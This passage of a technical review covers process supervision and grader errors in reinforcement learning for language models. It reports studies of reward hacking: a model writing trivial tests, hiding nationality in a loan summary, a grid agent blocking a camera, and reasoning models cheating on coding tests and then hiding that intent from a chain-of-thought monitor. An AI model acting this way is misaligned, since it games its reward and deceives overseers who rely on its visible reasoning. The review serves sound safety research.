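|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.11 | 39.80 |
| Product of step grades, always | 31.16 | 14.20 |
| Summed step grades, always | 67.70 | 34.00 |
| Product of step grades, only when every answer fails | 71.00 | 39.60 |
| Summed step grades, only when every answer fails (VeriGate) | 72.10 | 41.60 |

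Limiting when the grader's scores counted toward the reward prevented nearly all the damage, even with the product. The improvement over rewarding only final answers was small, averaging 3.0 percentage points across six tests for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. The abstract gives an average gain of about 20% because it averages relative changes, so a rise from 15.10% to 27.71% on one small test counts as 84%.

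The strongest case for step grades comes from hard problems. Agrawal and colleagues selected 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt failed after one pass of ordinary GRPO, and trained new policies on those alone. The policy trained on final answers solved 49.43% of GSM8K, while the one trained on the product of step grades solved 64.52% and the one trained with VeriGate solved 68.01%. They didn't report the untrained model's score, so step grades may only have done less harm than final-answer rewards.

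This kind of fallback relies on the step grader where the grader is least reliable. The grader's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH-500 but much less well on harder problems, and when every answer fails, there is no other check on its scores. Agrawal and colleagues prove that VeriGate is unaffected by any grader bias that raises all the summed rewards for a prompt by the same amount. But a bias that adds 0.1 to every step's grade raises the summed reward for the first of ten steps by 1.0 and for the first of three by only 0.3, so it can still favor long solutions.

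*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which trains agents that operate a computer's screen, always keeps the final result in the reward and adds the step grades as a second advantage. Each action's grade is its own score multiplied by a score for its group of actions, so a well-executed click gets a low grade if the group didn't help with the task.

### Grading a proof, and grading the grade

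A proof has no final answer to match, so the grader has to read the work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a grader that lists the problems it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A grader rewarded only for matching experts' scores can give a flawed proof the right score while listing problems that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model to check whether the reported problems were real, and included its verdict in the grader's reward. The average quality of the grader's reports, as measured by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

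The policy that writes the proofs also assesses its own work, and about a quarter of its reward depends on the accuracy of that assessment, so it can get more reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming that a bad proof is complete. As the policy improved, the developers retrained the grader on new proofs and eventually replaced expert labels with repeated automated checks. The method deals with two of the objections in *DeepSeek-R1*, because the grader reviews a whole proof without a fixed definition of a step, and retraining is built in. The extra check doesn't remove errors that both models share.

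### Rewarding steps for approval instead of results

So far the aim of step grades has been better answers. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) argued for them on safety grounds in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay for the research organisation Ought. A system trained on results learns whatever raises the measured result, including ways to raise it without improving the actual result. A system built from steps that people understand and endorse has less opportunity to do this. It can also work on questions such as long-range forecasts, where results come too late to train on.

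For this argument, it matters where a step's grade comes from. If a step gets credit because a later result was good, training can still reward a step that helped to fake the result. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to prevent this. Ordinary training credits step *t* with $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots$, whereas MONA credits it with

$$r_t + a_t$$

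where $a_t$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future. The overseer looks ahead, but the training algorithm passes no later reward back to the step.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its first reward is an overseer's approval of the tests, and its second is the share of those tests that the program passes. Careful tests get an approval of 0.8, and the program passes 60% of them. Trivial tests get 0.5, and the program passes them all. If training credits the first step with both rewards, trivial tests score higher, 1.5 to 1.4. MONA credits the first step with the approval alone, so careful tests score higher, 0.8 to 0.5, even if the overseer never discovers why trivial tests would have earned more total reward.

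Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with a language model. Ordinary training did lead to tests that were easier to pass and programs that were more often wrong, but the model didn't learn this strategy with MONA. In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then made a decision from the summary. The reward was biased by nationality, and the model learned to hide the nationality in the summary under ordinary training but not under MONA. The last experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera so that it could push in more boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

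The experiments are small, with two steps in the language-model tasks, and the researchers knew which trick to look for. They accept that a MONA agent may perform worse than an agent trained on results, because it won't learn a good strategy whose early steps look useless to the overseer. They also accept that the method blocks only tricks that span several steps. If a single step can fool the overseer, training will reinforce it, as it reinforced the empty sentence that Tiwari and colleagues' grader approved. Longer steps create more opportunities for this. The overseer's approval must also not depend on how things turned out, or $a_t$ will restore the incentive for multi-step tricks.

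MONA deliberately credits a part without regard to what follows it, which an earlier section described as risky. VeriGate does the opposite, using sums that count later steps as evidence about earlier ones. Including later rewards helps when the grades reliably reflect quality, but excluding them is safer when the policy can influence the grades.

### Visible work and private reasoning

Reasoning models write a long *chain of thought* before they respond. A developer could grade its steps in the same way, but this creates a problem that doesn't arise with a proof or a program. People may want to read the chain of thought to find out what the model is trying to do, and grading it can train the model to write steps that don't show this.

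Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, for instance by making a program exit before the tests ran. The model often wrote about its plan to cheat in its chain of thought. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the instances of two common cheats when it read the chain of thought along with the actions, and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

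They then lowered the reward whenever this monitor found an intention to cheat in the chain of thought. This stopped some of the cheating, but with enough training the policy kept cheating without mentioning it, and the monitor missed most of it. Because the penalty applied only to stated intentions, the policy earned the full reward when it cheated without stating them. This silent cheating is an exploitable false positive, and it does more harm than most because the developer also loses the best way to notice it.

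This is a reason not to train on the monitor's verdicts, but a developer can still read the chain of thought, stop a run or repair the tests. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. Keeping it from the graders removes the direct incentive to disguise it, though training on the visible output might still change the reasoning because the same parameters produce both. It also means giving up step grades for the reasoning, which then gets credit only through the model's final output.

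The case for process supervision is therefore clearest for steps that are part of the delivered work, such as the lines of a proof, an edit to a program or an agent's actions, because those have to be right whatever the model was thinking. In most of the mathematics experiments above, there is hardly any distinction between reasoning and delivered work, because the policy writes one text that serves as both. When a model keeps the two separate, a developer can ask for a written justification and grade that instead of the reasoning, but a persuasive justification may not describe how the model reached its answer.

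## How should a limited grading budget be spent?

A developer with a fixed budget can buy more grades for each rollout, a better grader or some of an expert's time. These options remove different kinds of error, so the best choice depends on which mistakes the grader makes. An error-free grader can also prevent a collapse, as an earlier section described, but only if the developer uses it often.

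### How many times to grade each rollout

A judge model may score the same output differently on different tries. Averaging several scores reduces this noise, but each extra grade leaves less money for rollouts.

Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the true reward between rollouts, and $s$ the standard deviation of the error in one grade. A rollout costs $c_r$ to generate and train on, and a grade costs $c_g$. If the developer averages *m* independent grades, a rollout's reward has variance $\tau^2 + s^2/m$, and a budget *B* pays for $B/(c_r + m c_g)$ rollouts. The noise in an update shrinks roughly like the noise in an average over rollouts, so its variance is proportional to

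$$\frac{1}{B}\Big(\tau^2 + \frac{s^2}{m}\Big)(c_r + m\,c_g)$$

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on *m*. The term $m\tau^2 c_g$ grows with *m*, and $s^2 c_r/m$ shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

$$m^* = \frac{s}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{c_r}{c_g}}$$

If the two spreads are equal and a rollout costs as much as nine grades, the best number of grades per rollout is three. With both spreads set to 1, a budget worth 180 grades buys 18 rollouts graded once, 15 graded three times or 10 graded nine times. The variances are 0.111, 0.089 and 0.111, so grading nine times is no better than grading once. If a grade costs as much as a rollout, the formula gives one grade per rollout, and any spare money should go to more rollouts.

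*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) measured the noise in one judge's scores. Qwen3-30B-A3B gave 16 scores from 1 to 10 to each of eight responses per prompt, for 1,000 prompts. The median agreement between the 16 rankings (Kendall's W, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.614, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59 between two rankings. If the scores themselves are correlated to the same degree, $s/\tau$ is about 0.84. The best number of grades is then two or three if a rollout uses as much of the budget as nine grades, and one if it uses as much as one grade.

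Grading an output repeatedly doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. The expected update depends on the output's expected grade, which averaging more grades doesn't change. Majority voting can make a systematic error more frequent. If a judge accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three votes accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of 15 votes accepts it 79% of the time. Votes from different judges give limited help, because judges share many of their mistakes.

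### Splitting one noisy score into thresholds

Patel and colleagues' method, ODRPO (ordinal decomposition for robust policy optimization), needs only one grade per rollout. It turns a score from 1 to 10 into ten yes-or-no results: whether the score is at least 1, at least 2 and so on. It then calculates an advantage for each threshold *k* and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{k} w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mu_k}{N_k}, \qquad w_k = \sqrt{k}\,\big(0.1 + 4\mu_k(1-\mu_k)\big)$$

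Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is 1 if rollout *i* scores at least *k*, and $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that does. $N_k$ is either the standard deviation, as in GRPO, or the mean, as in MaxRL, a related method. The product $\mu_k(1-\mu_k)$ is the variance at threshold *k*, so thresholds that split the group evenly get the most weight. A second version also reduces the weight on thresholds below the group's median score.

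The aim is to confine a grading error to the thresholds it crosses. This works for small errors but not large ones. Grading a 6 as a 7 affects only one threshold. But suppose four responses deserve 5 and four deserve 6, and the judge gives one of the 5s a 10. In GRPO, the advantage of the 6s falls from +1 to −0.08, and the misgraded response gets +2.5. In ODRPO with GRPO's normalization, the advantage of the 6s falls from +2.7 to −0.4, and the misgraded response gets +18.5 because it alone passes the top four thresholds. ODRPO later rescales the advantages over the whole batch, but that doesn't change these proportions.

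In training, ODRPO raised the average score on three benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.5 points over GRPO or MaxRL, with no measurable extra time per step. Patel and colleagues also compared it with majority voting. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with MaxRL and counted how often another judge preferred its answers to those of the untrained model. With one grade per rollout, MaxRL won 53.2% of comparisons. With voting, its best result was 54.6%, using 16 grades per rollout. ODRPO won 56.9% or 57.2% with one grade, depending on the weights.

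This large apparent saving may not come from handling noise better. If ODRPO helped mainly by containing noise, its lead over MaxRL should have shrunk as voting removed the noise. With 32 grades, the lead had grown instead, and the better version of ODRPO reached 59.8%. MaxRL was also a weak baseline for this test, because plain GRPO scored 56.9% with one grade.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

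If grader errors are random and the developer knows how common they are, the training algorithm can allow for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The *backward correction* replaces the grade $\tilde{r}$ with an estimate of the true reward:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

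Correcting rewards for grader errors requires both error rates. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. A right answer then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, so a poor grader can make the corrected rewards very large. At a J of 0.1, changing one verdict moves the corrected reward by 10.

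The *forward correction* requires only the false negative rate. It weights each accepted rollout by $\rho^-$ and each rejected one by $\rho^- - 1$, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. Making wrong answers less probable makes right ones more probable, so the average update is in the correct direction.

Both corrections only shift and rescale a grade of 0 or 1. Ordinary GRPO would cancel them because it subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore omit the division for both corrections, and for the forward correction they also omit subtracting the mean.

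They estimate the false negative rate during training with an *appeals* step. An answer-matching rule grades every rollout, and TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, reviews a random 10% of the rule's rejections. Suppose the rule accepts 40 of 100 rollouts, and TinyV overturns one of the six rejections it reviews. That suggests ten false negatives among the 60 rejections, so the estimated rate is 10/(40 + 10), or 20%. The estimate assumes that the rule never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV makes no mistakes.

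Cai and colleagues trained four models with real grading errors. These are the average scores on six mathematics tests:

| Model | Rule alone | Judge model alone | Rule with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
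| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule alone. Some of this gain may come from variation between training runs. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, appeals without the correction overturned fewer than 2% of all grades, yet the average score changed by 1.5 points. When each model had eight attempts per problem, the corrected version beat the rule on only two of the four models.

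It is also unclear how much the gains depend on knowing the error rate. A constant added to every grade doesn't change the expected update, so in theory the forward correction is ordinary training with a fixed baseline instead of the group's mean. In a test where the actual false negative rate was 20%, giving the correction rates from 10% to 30% made little difference. The fixed baseline also means that a group with no accepted answers still produces an update, which makes all of its answers less probable.

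The corrections did much better in tests with artificial errors, but uncorrected training was unusually fragile there. At a J of 0.7, it lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, whereas Rad and colleagues' policy lost only about two points on its programming problems at the same J. In another test, the false negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, which violates the assumption that errors are random. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6 without a correction, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one.

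Neither method can repair labels that are wrong every time. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half of the labels replaced by the model's own wrong answers. On MATH-500, it did about as well as plain GRPO and scored more than 3 points below training on clean data. They also tried Dr. GRPO, DAPO and other variants, with the same outcome. According to Gupta and Joshi, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. J is negative on wrongly labelled questions, so the update would have to change sign on those questions alone, and an average error rate doesn't identify them. In their survey, rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked.

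### Adding a second grader or improving the first

A second grader can remove the first grader's systematic errors as long as it doesn't make the same ones. Sending it only the outputs that the first grader is likely to have misjudged uses the least of the grading budget. When the first grader is an answer-matching rule, those are the outputs it rejected.

Gupta and Joshi report gains from two versions of this. Consulting TinyV on rejected answers raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. A hybrid grader, which applies a rule first and then a model, raised accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Replacing the rule entirely is riskier, since the judge model alone did worse than the rule on all four models in the table above.

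A grader that reviews only rejections can remove false negatives but can also add false positives, and Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported. These false positives matter most on hard problems, where few answers are right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are right, and the rule accepts 45 of those and nothing else. The second grader recovers the other five but also accepts 2% of the 950 wrong answers. J rises from 0.90 to 0.98, but 19 of the 69 accepted answers are now wrong, up from none. If those errors are random, training should still benefit. If the policy can learn to trigger them, they are more dangerous than the false negatives the developer paid to remove.

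Retraining a judge on wrong answers it accepts can reduce exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe retraining the judge under which five of ten mathematics runs had collapsed. Researchers searched for tokens that made the judge accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject those answers. The average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight runs that had collapsed on two datasets did so again. But a new search found other tokens that made the retrained judges accept 8.75% to 31% of wrong answers. The evidence also comes from only one pairing of policy and judge.

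Repairing a test suite can be cheaper, because the developer pays for it once instead of at every rollout. In one surveyed study, researchers sampled 16 programs per task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false positives. In another study, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. These repairs remove systematic errors at their source, but only those the audit finds.

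### Grading fewer criteria

When a judge needs a separate call for each rubric criterion, a developer can save money by skipping the criteria that would reveal least. The theory that Yazdani and colleagues use for weighting verdicts also measures how much a criterion is expected to reveal about a rollout of quality *z*:

$$I_j(z) = \frac{a_j^2\,\phi(u_j)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}$$

As before, $P_j$ is the chance of a "met" verdict, $a_j$ is the discrimination, $u_j = a_j(z - b_j)$ and $\phi$ is the normal density. For a criterion with a discrimination of 1, this *Fisher information* is 0.64 if the rollout has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion and 0.12 if the chance is 98%. At a 50% chance, doubling the discrimination quadruples the information.

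The method starts with the criterion that has the most information summed over the group's rollouts. After the judge grades it, the method updates its estimate of each rollout's quality and picks the next criterion. On rollouts from trained policies, the resulting advantages had an average correlation of 0.95 with those from the full rubric, even though the judge skipped 21% of the criteria.

A policy trained on half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of one trained by ordinary GRPO on the full rubric. The same method with every criterion beat GRPO by 1.7 points, so halving the budget lost nearly all of that advantage. Each condition had only one training run.

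Choosing criteria this way saves money but doesn't make any verdict more accurate, and it could hide a new problem. Checking a criterion that nearly every rollout meets, such as not recommending a dangerous dose, provides little information, so the judge would rarely check it. If the policy later stopped meeting that criterion, the reward might not reflect the change for some time. Also grading a few randomly chosen criteria would limit this risk.

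### Using a small amount of expert time

For tasks such as planning research, only a few people may be able to give reliable grades, and they can't read every rollout. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies a method in which an expert writes detailed feedback on a small number of outputs. The developers use this feedback to improve a cheaper grader, which then supplies the reward. As the policy changes, the expert reviews new outputs and the developers update the grader again.

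A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The cheap grader started as a copy of the policy's own model. Training directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 samples, raised those scores by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table gives the share of that gain each method achieved:

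| How the cheap grader used the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's grading instructions only | 8% | 39% |
| A rubric written from the feedback | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on the feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Fine-tuning was clearly better than changing the prompt. For the research plans, the rubrics did no better than the original instructions. The written feedback also mattered, because graders fine-tuned only on the expert's scores were much easier to exploit.

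In the experiments with prompts, the expert spent most of their time choosing between versions of the cheap grader and checking whether the policy had started to exploit it. Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most useful outputs for feedback, such as those on which the cheap grader's scores varied most, but this was no better than choosing at random.

This approach can remove the cheap grader's systematic errors, including new ones the policy has learned to trigger, because the feedback covers recent outputs. It can't remove the expert's own errors. Ye and Benton measured success by the expert model's scores, so a policy that had learned to exploit the expert would have appeared to succeed. A human expert might also be less consistent than the expert model, whose repeated scores for the same output typically differed by 4 to 5 points out of 100.

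### What to measure during a run

All of these choices depend on knowing which errors the grader makes on the current policy's outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on those outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking an independent score alongside the reward.

Measuring both rates requires checking some accepted outputs and some rejected ones. Suppose the grader accepts 30% of rollouts. An expert checks 100 accepted outputs and finds 20 wrong, then checks 100 rejected ones and finds 5 right. Every 1,000 rollouts would then include about 60 false positives among 725 wrong answers and 35 false negatives among 275 right ones. The false positive rate is therefore 8%, the false negative rate is 13% and J is 0.79. Because the expert checked only 100 accepted outputs, the false positive rate could plausibly be from 6% to 12%.

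Comparing an early check with a late one shows whether the grader's errors are changing. If the false positive rate has risen, the wrong outputs that the grader accepts will often show which weakness the policy has learned to exploit. An early check can't reveal this, since the policy may take hundreds of steps to find the weakness. Random errors at a steady rate call for more training or a correction, but a rising false positive rate calls for a different grader.

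The independent score shows whether the outputs are getting better. Ye and Benton had the expert score 100 outputs about every 50 steps and stopped to update the grader when the score had clearly fallen. If the expert only marks outputs right or wrong, and around half are right, two checks of 100 can reliably detect a fall of about 20 percentage points. Smaller declines need larger samples or several checks in a row.

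Another model can provide the independent score cheaply, but it may share the training grader's weaknesses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with reasoning models as judges produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. One policy won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test this way. A different kind of check, such as a longer test suite or a person with enough time, is less likely to make the training grader's mistakes.
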